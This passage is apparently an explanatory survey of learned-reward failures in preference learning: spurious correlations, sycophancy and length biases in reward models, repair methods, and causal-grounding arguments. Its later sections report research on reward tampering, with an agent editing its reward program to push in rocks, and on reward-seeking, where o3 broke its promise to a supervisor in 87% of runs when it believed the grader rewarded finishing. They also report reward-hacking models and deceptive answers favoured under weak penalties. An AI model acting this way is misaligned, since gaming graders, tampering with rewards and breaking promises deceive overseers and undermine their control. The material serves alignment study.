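One simulated judge chose at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model, which made just under 3% of its labels wrong. The reward learned from these labels was at least as accurate on test comparisons as one learned from perfect labels, but the resulting policy did far worse. In some cases, a reward with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from less data. Adding more comparisons from the noisy judge seemed to make the results worse, although random errors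 should average out. This may be because the comparisons were not independent, since each run appeared in hundreds of them.

Hiding information from the reward model had the largest effect. In a separate feeding experiment, the policy succeeded in 97.3% of runs when the reward model received data on the food's location, and in 4.0% when it did not. Without those data, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99.0% of runs even though it could not observe the food either. The reward model therefore needed the location data to learn what to reward, even though a policy could perform the task without them.

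The Itch Scratching task remained hard even with perfect labels, no distractors and all the relevant inputs. Scratching requires touching the right spot, moving a minimum distance from the last point of contact and not pressing too hard. The network did not learn to combine these conditions. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added an input that recorded whether the robot had scratched.

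Tien and colleagues also tried two repairs. The first penalised the policy for straying from the situations in the training data. A separate network estimated how far it had strayed, but the policy exploited that network's errors as well, so performance got worse. The second repair collected new data during training. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten runs from the latest policy, added comparisons involving them, and trained the reward and the policy further. The policy's success rate was still low, even though the reward model's accuracy stayed high.

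That second result is discouraging, because a single well-chosen record was enough to correct the shopper's learned reward. But the shopper had two inputs, while these robots have a dozen or more, most of them continuous, so when new comparisons rule out one mistake, the policy can probably exploit another. Tien and colleagues call this experiment preliminary.

### Choosing better comparisons

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) studies a learner that has a fixed collection of runs and can ask a limited number of questions about them. The paper uses six small grid tasks with deliberate correlations. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stops. Successful runs end with the agent standing at the goal, so calm water predicts success, but an agent rewarded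 for calm water can earn that reward by standing still anywhere. In the other tasks, the goal is usually in one place during training, or the key the agent must fetch is usually yellow.

IMPEC keeps a list of runs ranked by preference instead of comparing random pairs. It uses a network that estimates its own uncertainty to choose the new run whose rank would be most informative, then asks a person to compare that run with a few on the list to find its place. About five well-chosen comparisons can place a run between the tenth and eleventh on a list of 30, and the learner can then infer from the order how it compares with all 30.

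With the same number of questions, IMPEC had a higher average return than random comparisons in all six tasks. In a task where the agent must avoid lava, the averages were 17.65 for IMPEC and 8.70 for random comparisons. In each training run, the reward favoured either the right goal or the spurious feature, so the averages combine successes and failures. IMPEC mainly reduced how often runs failed. In a larger test with 25 repetitions, 2 runs failed with IMPEC and 6 with random comparisons, though that difference could still be due to chance (p = 0.08).

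Results from random comparisons also improved with more data, but slowly. Some runs still failed with six times as many comparisons as IMPEC had used, and the results matched IMPEC's consistency only with ten times as many. More data helped here because the collection contained some runs that separated the goal from the correlate. Chen and colleagues kept the judge's errors rare, but a ranking method may be sensitive to them because one wrong answer can misplace a run relative to many others.

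### Biases in language reward models

Reward models for text are easier to test, because an experimenter can change one property of an answer and compare the scores. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models this way. Four were recent, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa, a smaller language model.

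One test for length bias used school mathematics problems with three answers to each: a correct one averaging 171 words, an incorrect one averaging 184, and a padded version of the correct one averaging 477. A reward model unaffected by length would rank each correct answer above the incorrect one equally often. The DeBERTa model did little better than chance at ranking the unpadded correct answer above the incorrect one, but it usually ranked the padded answer above the incorrect one. Several newer models had the opposite bias and often scored the incorrect answer above the padded correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the usual reward for length, and they seem to have overcorrected.

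All five models also penalised expressions of uncertainty. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Wrong answers scored higher when stated flatly than when hedged, so training on these scores would reward a chatbot for sounding certain when it was wrong. The order of the answer options mattered too, with differences of 2% to 28% between positions.

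For sycophancy, Fein and colleagues used only questions on which a reward model already gave its highest score to the right answer. They then added a suggestion from the user to the question and recorded how often the model gave its highest score to the answer that agreed with it:

| Reward model | Agreement when the user is wrong | Agreement when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
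| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

The left-hand column should be 0% and the right-hand column 100%. Even the best model switched to the user's wrong answer on almost a quarter of the questions it had ranked correctly.

The style bias was weaker. Fein and colleagues measured how much each of 4,800 answers resembled a language model's writing by comparing the answer's probability under that model with its probability under nine others. The average correlation between this measure and the reward was only about 0.1, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with the style of particular language models. A chatbot trained on such a reward may score higher because it writes in a favoured style.

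### Removing a direction

Fein and colleagues corrected some of these biases without retraining the reward models. A reward model turns each text into a long list of numbers, h, and calculates the score from that list. To find the part that represents length, they averaged h over padded correct answers and subtracted its average over ordinary correct answers. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p. They then replaced h with

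h − (p · h)p,

which removes whatever part of h lies along p. If h were (3, 4) and p were (1, 0), the new list would be (0, 4), and texts that differed only in the first number would get the same score.

The correction worked for length, hedging and, in three of the models, answer order. The correlation between the DeBERTa model's scores and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 on RewardBench 2, whose questions were not used to find the direction. Average accuracy on that benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction. When the models chose the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem, the chosen answer was right 62.1% of the time before correction and 62.8% after.

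The right strength of correction varied by model. Fein and colleagues also attached a low, medium or high confidence rating to each answer and checked whether the reward models favoured high confidence more when they ranked the question correctly. Removing the confidence directions completely raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, because there it also removed useful information.

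The method failed for sycophancy because it could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other problems. Fein and colleagues expect the style bias to resist a simple correction too, because style is entangled with content.

### What the comparisons would have to contain

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out what the data must be like for a reward model to work on new texts. They treat each comparison as if it came from a medical study. The prompt and the two answers are the treatment, and the person's choice is the outcome. The reward model has to predict what people would choose if someone showed them a different prompt and pair. Recorded choices are enough for this under three assumptions:

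- Consistency: the recorded choice is the one the person would make when shown that prompt and pair.
- No confounding: the texts that people see are unrelated to what they would choose.
- Positivity: every prompt has some chance of appearing with every pair of answers.

Positivity, the assumption that every case has some chance of appearing in the data, is unrealistic for whole texts because any data set contains only a tiny fraction of all possible texts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that the reward depends only on certain features of the text, such as accuracy and tone, and that every combination of those features has some chance of appearing. A reward model can then score a new answer using people's choices between answers with the same features.

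Ordinary data collection violates these assumptions. On many chat services, the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers. Medical experts, for example, ask about specialised topics, receive answers full of jargon and tend to like them. Their expertise is a confounder because it affects both the texts and the choice between them. A reward model trained on these records may learn to score jargon highly in answers to medical questions, even when the person asking is a worried patient.

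Features also tend to occur together. Complete answers are rarely short, so the data contain few answers that are both. To measure the effect, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a data set in which each answer has one score for truthfulness and another for following instructions. They defined the reward as a quarter of the first plus three-quarters of the second, and varied the correlation between the scores in the training data. They then tested each reward model on new comparisons with the same correlation and on others where the two scores were negatively correlated:

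| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The middle column hardly changes, so a designer who tested only on similar data would not notice the problem. The correlation in the full data set is 0.63, close to the third row. Both features affect this reward, so the error is in their weights. With unlimited data the reward model would learn the right weights, because even at a correlation of 0.9 some answers score high on one feature and low on the other.

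A second experiment added confounding. Some judges wanted helpful answers and wrote ordinary requests, while others wanted harmless answers and wrote prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. When the training data showed each group judging only its own kind of prompt, all the reward models were below 55% accurate at predicting a group's choices on the other kind. Accuracy rose as the training data mixed prompts and judges more evenly. A network designed to discard information about which group wrote the prompt did better than a plain one, especially under strong confounding. But all these models were given a label stating each judge's aim, which real data seldom include.

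Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning prompts to judges at random and creating answers with rare combinations of features. These steps would help a reward model predict the judges' choices, but those choices could still fail to reflect the intended reward, as they do when judges prefer longer answers to more accurate ones.

### Penalising a named feature

If the designer already knows which feature to ignore, a penalty during training can discourage the reward model from using it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, group answers by that feature, for example into short, medium and long ones. Training then minimises

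comparison loss + λ × (differences between the groups' distributions of rewards),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a high λ, short and long answers must receive a similar spread of rewards.

If long answers really are better on average, this penalty also removes a justified difference. Wang and colleagues therefore tested a second version that compares chosen answers only with other chosen answers, and rejected ones only with other rejected ones. This version allows length and reward to be related as long as the relation comes from people's choices. Neither version guarantees that a particular answer would keep its score if its length changed, because equal distributions are a weaker condition.

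In Wang and colleagues' test of sycophancy, the phrase "Yes, you are right" opened the chosen answer in 80% of comparisons and the rejected answer in the other 20%, so a reward model could predict four out of five choices from the phrase alone. They then trained chatbots on each reward and drew 50 answers to every test prompt. With the ordinary reward, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of the prompts. The first version of the penalty reduced this to 62.6% and the second to 19.8%. However, the user's suggestion in these prompts was always correct, so the test measured reliance on a stock phrase more than agreement with false claims.

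The penalty also reduced other biases, but sometimes lowered accuracy. In film reviews where positive ratings had been correlated with mentions of acting, the second version cut the bias from 20.9 to 7.7 points but lowered accuracy on reviews that mention acting from 71.8% to 60.6%. The first version cut the bias only to 13.2 points but raised accuracy to 86.2%.

The designer decides what is spurious. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "true" causality in their paper "represents the user's belief about what is true". A feature the designer doesn't list gets no penalty, so if the designer lists length but not bullet points, and both predict people's choices, the reward model can rely more heavily on bullet points.

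### Training on rewritten answers

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) introduces Crome, a method from Google DeepMind. Crome first prompts a language model to list the qualities that make an answer to a given question good, such as accuracy or relevance. The language model then rewrites an answer to make one of these qualities better or worse while changing as little else as possible. Each original and its rewrite form a new comparison in which the better answer is known.

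A rewrite often changes other things too, since a clearer answer may also be longer. To counter this, Crome takes the same two answers, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answers the new question, so the longer one should get no credit for its length. For a tie, training minimises

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2.

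On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, Crome raised the average accuracy of one model from 81.2% to 87.8%. RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons, reached 82.5%. Crome's largest gain over RRM was on safety questions, where it scored 87.1% and RRM 74.7%. Crome also did better than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of altered text, such as paraphrases and answers with irrelevant additions. But with a different type of reward model, Crome did worse than RRM on difficult chat questions, scoring 65.8% against 69.2%.

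The language model identifies the features that matter, and the designer doesn't need to list the spurious ones. The ties discourage the reward model from relying on any unlisted feature that raises an answer's score whatever the question, as length often does. They should help less with sycophancy, because an answer that agrees with a user's opinion has no opinion to agree with once the question changes. The method also depends on the language model identifying the right features. If it lists a confident tone as a mark of quality, the rewrites will train the reward model to score confident answers higher.

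Srivastava and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions, the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features, so the method can handle a great many of them. The proof assumes that each rewrite changes one quality and that the qualities that matter never affect spurious features. They acknowledge that changing a quality can change spurious features, which is one reason they include the ties.

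### Splitting the representation

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to do without a list of any kind. Their method, CausalRM, splits the reward model's internal description of an answer into a part they call causal and a part they call non-causal. The score depends only on the first part. Four pressures shape the split during training:

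- The causal part has to predict people's choices.
- A penalty on the information in each part encourages the network to keep only what it needs.
- A second network tries to predict the choices from the non-causal part, and training changes that part to make it fail.
- The two parts together must be enough to reconstruct the original description.

Yang and colleagues tested it with a phrase that carries no information about quality. They put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. If the additions were independent, only the chosen answer had the phrase in 64% of pairs, and only the rejected one in 4%, so the phrase pointed to the right choice 16 times out of 17 when it differed. In the test data, chosen and rejected answers were equally likely to have it. The table gives the loss of accuracy compared with training on unaltered data:

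| Reward model | Similar test data | Other data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.4 points | 5.8 points |
| GoalRM | 8.9 points | 3.8 points |
| InfoRM | 4.0 points | 2.5 points |
| CausalRM | 1.7 points | 1.1 points |

CausalRM's scores also varied little with length on mathematics problems. Training a language model on these scores raised accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks from 66.9% to 74.0%. Accuracy reached 67.8% with a standard reward model and 72.5% with GoalRM, which learns representations that distinguish good answers from bad ones.

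It is less clear why the method works. Training, rather than a person or outside model, sorts features by whether they predict people's choices, and spurious features also predict them. The second network pushes predictive features out of the non-causal part, so a phrase that predicts choices well should end up in the part that determines the score. Much of the benefit may come from limiting the information in the causal part. InfoRM has such a limit without the split, and it also lost much less accuracy than the standard model. But the limit alone was not enough for mathematics, where training on InfoRM's scores lowered accuracy to 48.0%. If a feature always accompanied good answers in the data, none of the four pressures would identify it as spurious.

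### Asking people for their reasons

Judges can also explain their choices. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a person who prefers a run in which a robot lifts a large red box to one in which it lifts a small blue box. The choice alone could reflect a preference for large boxes or for red ones, but the explanation "because the box is large" shows that size was the reason.

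ReCouPLe uses a language model to turn the reason given for a choice between two runs into a direction in the reward model's representation space. It splits each run's representation into a part along that direction and a remainder. Training requires the first part to explain the choice. In the strict version, the remainder must contribute equally to both runs' rewards. A looser version only requires the remainder to matter less than the first part.

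In one set of tasks, a simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in some tasks and always blue in others. Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours. For the task of picking up the larger cube, these were the accuracies after the swap, when the reward models had trained on two tasks from numerical descriptions of the scene or on four tasks from camera images:

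| Method | Two tasks, numerical data | Four tasks, images |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons from one task | 54.0% | 16.7% |
| Comparisons from all tasks | 60.0% | 53.3% |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 82.0% | 96.0% |

An accuracy of 16.7% is far below chance, which suggests that the first reward model usually followed the colour. However, ReCouPLe scored lower than ordinary training on all the tasks (86.0% against 90.7%) for pulling the larger cube, with four tasks and numerical data. ReCouPLe also does not need a reason for every comparison. With reasons for only a quarter of them, its accuracy for picking up the larger cube was still 78.3%.

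A reason alone cannot rule out a spurious feature, because the network that represents the runs is also learned. If every large cube in the data were red, the network could represent redness along the direction for "larger" and still satisfy every requirement. The tasks with large blue cubes make this harder, because the same direction must also explain choices in which the larger cube is blue. Reasons seem to help the learner make better use of varied data, since ordinary training on the same tasks did much worse.

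With this method, the judge states what mattered in each comparison, and training treats everything else as irrelevant to that choice. This removes many unlisted spurious features, but it can also remove real considerations the judge did not mention. Someone who explains a choice with "it was faster" may also have cared that the robot did not break anything.

The experiments did not test this, because a program wrote the reasons. In the cube task, the reason was always correct. In other tasks, the program drew reasons at random from the components of the true reward, and was more likely to draw those that favoured the chosen run more. Hwang and colleagues note that real explanations may be noisy or expensive to collect. People may also give a respectable reason for a choice they made on other grounds. For example, they may praise an answer's accuracy when they liked it because it agreed with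 them.

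## What causal grounding would require, and whether the charge holds

The charge that these methods lack causal grounding amounts to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The reward comes from data that somebody observed, not from data that somebody produced by intervening.
2. Observational data do not in general determine what happens under intervention.
3. An agent that optimises a reward intervenes.
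4. So a designer cannot rely on the reward once an agent optimises it.

The argument fits learned rewards better than hand-designed ones. Randløv and Alstrøm devised the bonus that sent their cyclist round in circles, and they misjudged how the agent would respond to it rather than being misled by data. A shaping reward added as a difference of potentials leaves the optimal policy unchanged, even when the potential comes from bad data.

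### Agents and designers who intervene

Agents often produce their own data. Bareinboim and colleagues distinguish off-policy learning, which uses data from someone else's behaviour, from online learning, where the agent tries policies in its environment and observes the results. An online agent therefore learns the effects of its actions by intervening.

An agent that learns online can discover what its actions do without discovering whether its reward is right. For example, a delivery robot with a learned reward for a lit lamp can find the right switch by trying them all, but that does not test whether a lit lamp is worth anything. Online learning answers the charge only if the agent receives the intended reward as it learns, as the agents in Li and colleagues' windy grids did.

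Designers can also intervene when they collect the data. To measure how length affects raters, they can write pairs of answers that differ only in length and assign them to raters at random. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest repeating such experiments, using a reward model with interpretable features to help decide which feature of an answer to change next. In Crome, a language model makes a similar intervention by rewriting answers. Learning from comparisons is therefore observational only when designers collect the comparisons passively.

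Demonstrations are harder to control because the demonstrator decides what to do. But an experimenter can still unplug the lamp or close the lift to see whether the courier's behaviour depends on the lamp. This is often enough to rule out a reward for the lamp.

### Assumptions that close the gap

Observational data can determine the effects of an intervention under the right assumptions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar prove that, under consistency, no confounding and positivity, the share of people who chose one answer over another in the records equals the share who would choose it if an experimenter assigned them that pair. The difference between the two answers' rewards then follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. If 80% of people choose A over B, the difference is log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39.

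A causal diagram can justify imitation when the imitator's inputs meet the backdoor condition. Demonstrations from sufficiently different environments can identify a reward up to a constant if the learner knows how the demonstrator plans.

The reward is then as reliable as the assumptions, and a designer can secure some of these better than others. Randomly assigning prompts to raters rules out confounding by design. A designer can count examples to check whether any combination of known features is missing from the data, but this won't detect a feature that nobody listed. Similarly, drone footage cannot confirm that a causal diagram is right to omit tail lights.

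### Agents that stay close to their data

The third premise is a matter of degree. If an agent changes little about the behaviour in its data, it seldom reaches the unfamiliar situations where a learned reward is most likely to be wrong. Developers of chatbots commonly enforce this with a penalty. The model maximises

average learned reward − β × KL(π, π₀),

where π₀ is the model before this training, π is the model after it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the answers y that the new model gives. The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

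π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β).

Suppose a model can give an ordinary, an excellent or a deceptive answer to a question. The learned rewards for these answers are 0, 2 and 5, while the intended rewards are 0, 2 and −5. The original model gives the deceptive answer one time in a thousand.

| Penalty | Ordinary | Excellent | Deceptive | Average learned reward | Average intended reward |
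|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| β = 2 | 76.2% | 22.8% | 1.0% | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| β = 1 | 50.6% | 41.1% | 8.3% | 1.24 | 0.41 |
| β = 0.5 | 3.2% | 19.1% | 77.7% | 4.27 | −3.51 |

With a strong penalty, the model improves without much deception, but it still gives the ordinary answer three times out of four. With a weak penalty, it mostly deceives. The learned reward rises with each row of the table, so a designer who looks only at that column would choose the worst setting. To choose well, the designer needs some measurement of the intended reward. The distance estimate can also be wrong. In Tien and colleagues' work, the policy exploited errors in the network meant to keep it near the data.

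Staying close to the data also doesn't help when a cause is hidden. In the tail-light example, a learner that accelerates exactly as often as the driver still gets the distance wrong half the time, because its choice does not depend on the tail light. Removing that dependence is an intervention, even though every action the learner takes appears in the records.

The argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that a learned reward has no guarantee under optimisation unless somebody supplies assumptions or experiments that connect the data to the agent's actions. Without that guarantee, the reward may still work. For example, the shopper with the reward 0.5x + 0.5z buys the right good when the wrong one is expensive. A reward can also fail for reasons other than confusing correlation with causation. Tien and colleagues' feeding robot had the spoon's position as an input, which was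 a real cause of the reward, but learned the wrong function of it.

### What grounding would take

A causally grounded reward needs the right variables. When Tien and colleagues hid the food's location from the reward model, the feeding robot almost always failed. The effect of one variable can also depend on another. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that a summary should be more concise than a piece of creative writing, so the best length depends on the task. Suppose the ideal conciseness is 8 out of 10 for summaries and 3 for stories, the reward falls with the square of the distance from the ideal, and three-quarters of the data are summaries. A reward model that ignores the task would do best on average with a single ideal of 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 3 = 6.75, so it would prefer stories that are far too terse.

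The features under suspicion must also vary independently of one another, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of features. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations. If each feature adds a fixed amount to the reward, 11 numbers describe the whole function, and 11 well-chosen cases can determine them when there is no noise. If every pair of features can also interact, the function takes 56 numbers. A designer who assumes a simple form needs much less data, but the conciseness example shows how such an assumption can be wrong.

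Some combinations of features rarely occur unless someone creates them. For example, professional questions tend to get formal answers, so few records pair a professional question with an informal answer. Invariance methods rely on variation that already exists between groups of demonstrators, and they fail when the groups are too few or too alike.

Then the designer needs an explicit model of what the demonstrator or rater saw and wanted. Tail lights illustrate the part about seeing. The part about wanting causes trouble even in a perfectly randomised experiment, because raters want different things. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar cite a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that averaging over such differences amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each option by how often it wins across all its pairings. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to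 worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A reward model trained on equal numbers of each pairing scores B highest, although most raters prefer A to both alternatives. This happens without a confounder or a spurious feature. Whether B or A is the better answer depends on how the designer wants to weigh the two groups, and the comparisons contain no information about that.

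Finally, grounding requires a test by intervention, which means changing the suspected feature and measuring the intended reward. An experimenter can light the lamp with no robot near the desk and check whether the customer has received a parcel. To test a learned reward as a whole, the designer can let an agent optimise it and judge the results by some other means. If the reward then changes, it needs testing again, because the agent may find a new mistake in it. After 50 rounds of new comparisons, the robots trained by Tien and colleagues still mostly failed.

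### Agents that adapt must model causes

One theorem seems to show that agents need causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that any agent able to adapt to a sufficiently large set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. An agent adapts, in this sense, if its expected result after each change stays within some amount δ of the best possible one.

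The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's decisions by finding the exact point at which a change in the environment makes the agent switch decisions. For example, suppose an agent guesses whether a delivery will be late and scores 1 if it is right. We want to know q, the probability that rain makes a delivery late. We tell the agent that with probability p we will make it rain, and otherwise we will make sure the delivery is on time. The probability of lateness is then p × q. An optimal agent switches its guess from "on time" to "late" when this passes 0.5. If it switches at p = 0.625, then q must be 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

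If the agent is only approximately optimal, the estimate is less exact. With δ = 0.05, the agent might switch when p × q is anywhere between 0.475 and 0.525, so our estimate of q could be from about 0.76 to 0.84. Richens and Everitt proved that for small δ, the error grows in proportion to δ. They also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find approximately optimal policies after such changes.

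The theorem has demanding conditions:

- The agent must cope with every *local intervention*, which changes a variable without reference to the others, and with every random mixture of these. It also has to know which change has occurred.
- The best decision must depend on the environment. Otherwise the agent could ignore every change.
- The agent's decision must not affect the environment on its way to affecting the result. Guessing whether a delivery will be late meets this condition. Making the delivery does not, so the theorem does not cover an ordinary MDP.
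- It holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely balanced, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the results but never their average.

Work on the MDP restriction has continued in a later paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, which *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites. Mediation is the case where decisions act through the environment.

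Richens and Everitt's result supports the second premise of the charge, since a method that gains no causal information cannot produce an agent that handles every such change. But the result assumes more robustness than most designers need. A delivery robot has to cope with a few buildings, not all possible mixtures of interventions on them.

More importantly, the theorem concerns the agent's knowledge of the world. It takes the agent's objective as given, excludes changes to it, and leaves open whether it is the intended one. A robot that has learned a reward for the lit lamp could have a perfect causal model of the building, and would use that model to pursue the same reward by finding the light switch sooner.

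### Approval is a real cause of the label

A reward model predicts which answer a rater will choose, and its prediction doesn't alter that choice, so the theorem can apply to it. If a reward model kept predicting raters' choices correctly under every local intervention, it would have to contain a causal model of those choices. That would be a great success by the standards of causal inference.

It would also reproduce every flaw in the raters' judgement. If raters approve of confident or flattering answers, then confidence and flattery cause approval, and approval causes the label. Randomising the texts, blocking backdoor paths and removing spurious correlations with the label would all leave these effects in place, because they are causal. The more accurately the reward model captures the causes of approval, the better it can guide an agent to win approval by any available means.

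This is the hardest objection to causal grounding as a remedy. One reply is that designers can make accuracy the target instead of approval. That works where somebody can check the result, as with arithmetic or a delivered parcel. But for many tasks the only available measurement is another judgement, by a better-informed rater or a stronger program, and the learner then recovers the causes of that judgement.

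### Paths from action to reward

The objection becomes more serious when the agent can affect the judge. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses this with *causal influence diagrams*. Square nodes stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises, and circles for everything else. Solid arrows represent causal influence, and dotted arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides.

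Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. Influence runs only along the arrows. So an agent can have an instrumental goal to change something only if that thing lies on a directed path from one of its decisions to a reward. For a chatbot that learns from a rater's continuing feedback, two such paths are

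answer → accuracy → rater's approval → reward

answer → rater's mood → rater's approval → reward

The designer hopes training will strengthen the first path, but the second is equally open. Removing an irrelevant feature from the reward model's inputs can close one path at a time, but no such change can close every path through the rater's approval, because the reward depends on that approval.

A missing path proves that there is no instrumental goal, but finding a path proves only that such a goal is possible. Even if there is a path from the rater's mood to approval, the mood may have no effect on approval, or the agent may be unable to predict it.

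*Reward tampering* is inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward. A chatbot that pads its answers to score higher is exploiting a spurious feature, but it would be tampering if it changed how the rater judges. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms already influence users' emotions to get more "likes". They also cite a bug in some versions of *Super Mario* that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent might use such a bug to set its own score.

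Their running example is a grid that contains three rocks and one diamond. At each step the agent's reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. Suppose the agent can also edit the program that computes this, and reverses its signs:

| Plan | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Push the diamond into the goal area | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse the signs and push in three rocks | 3 | −3 |

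An agent that maximises its observed reward prefers the second plan. Everitt and colleagues describe designs that remove this incentive. In one of them, *current-RF optimisation*, the agent evaluates future states with its current reward function (RF). The second plan then scores −3, so the agent has no reason to edit the program for the sake of reward.

This protects a reward function from being changed, whether or not it is a good one. It does not prevent an agent from tampering with the function's inputs. An agent might hold a picture of a diamond in front of the camera, and an unaltered program would count it as a diamond. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem with its own solutions. They aim throughout to keep an agent from corrupting a well-designed reward process, so their principles complement the search for a correct reward.

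Freezing the reward before training starts also closes some of these paths. The agent's actions cannot change demonstrations that have already been recorded, and the agent has no incentive to influence raters if the reward model no longer receives feedback. It can still exploit errors already in the reward model.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

An agent that cannot alter its grader, the process that scores its outputs, can still learn to work out what the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a language model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. This is hard to observe while the grader rewards what the developers want, because a model that follows the grader then behaves identically to one that follows the developers.

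Højmark and colleagues, from the testing organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore intervened on the beliefs. They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles, papers and other documents that presented some claim about the grader as true. The documents described what the grader rewards but not how any AI behaves, so that the copies had no examples of AI behaviour to imitate.

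Changing one belief alone gave ambiguous results, because a model that learns that the grader likes a coding style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. So one copy of the model learned that the grader preferred a style and that users or developers preferred its opposite, and a second copy learned the reverse. Reward-seeking is measured by how much more often the first copy uses the style than the second does.

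They applied this to four stages of a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The increase was smaller in two of the four main sets, and the evidence there was mixed.

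A further test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then could finish its task only by using it. In one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who demand honesty. In the other, they described the reverse. These are the shares of runs in which the model broke its promise:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
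|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. At the late stage, the model broke its promise about as often before it read any documents as after it read ones describing a grader that rewards finishing, so nearly all the change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern. An honest result from the late model is therefore weak evidence about what it would do if it thought nobody was grading honesty.

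Højmark and colleagues tested the measure on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It identified the right target in most cases, but on three of four sets of tasks the user-pleasing model appeared to favour the grader slightly over the user. They attribute this to weak training of that model. The measure also rose from 33 to 86 points after the open model gpt-oss-120b was trained in a way that taught it to hack rewards. For another model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood Research, the safety organisation that trained both reward-hacking models, believed that Kimi had learned to hack less thoroughly, and Højmark and colleagues note in their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), that the smaller rise fits this view.

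The trend may not be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find the trend. One run of o3 and one failed replication are not enough to show which features of training produce reward-seeking.

### Why varied training may not remove it

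The usual remedy for a spurious feature is more varied training data. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a small share of training levels was enough to weaken the agent's tendency to run to the right.

That cure depends on training examples in which the wrong goal earns less reward than the right one. No such examples exist when the wrong goal is the grader's approval. If developers add a task that the grader judges differently from them, a model that follows the grader earns more than one that does what they intended. For example, if the grader is wrong on 2% of tasks and gives a reward of 1 for each approved answer, a model that always gives the answer the grader approves averages 1.00, and one that always does what the developers intended averages 0.98. If the developers correct the grader, the two models earn the same.

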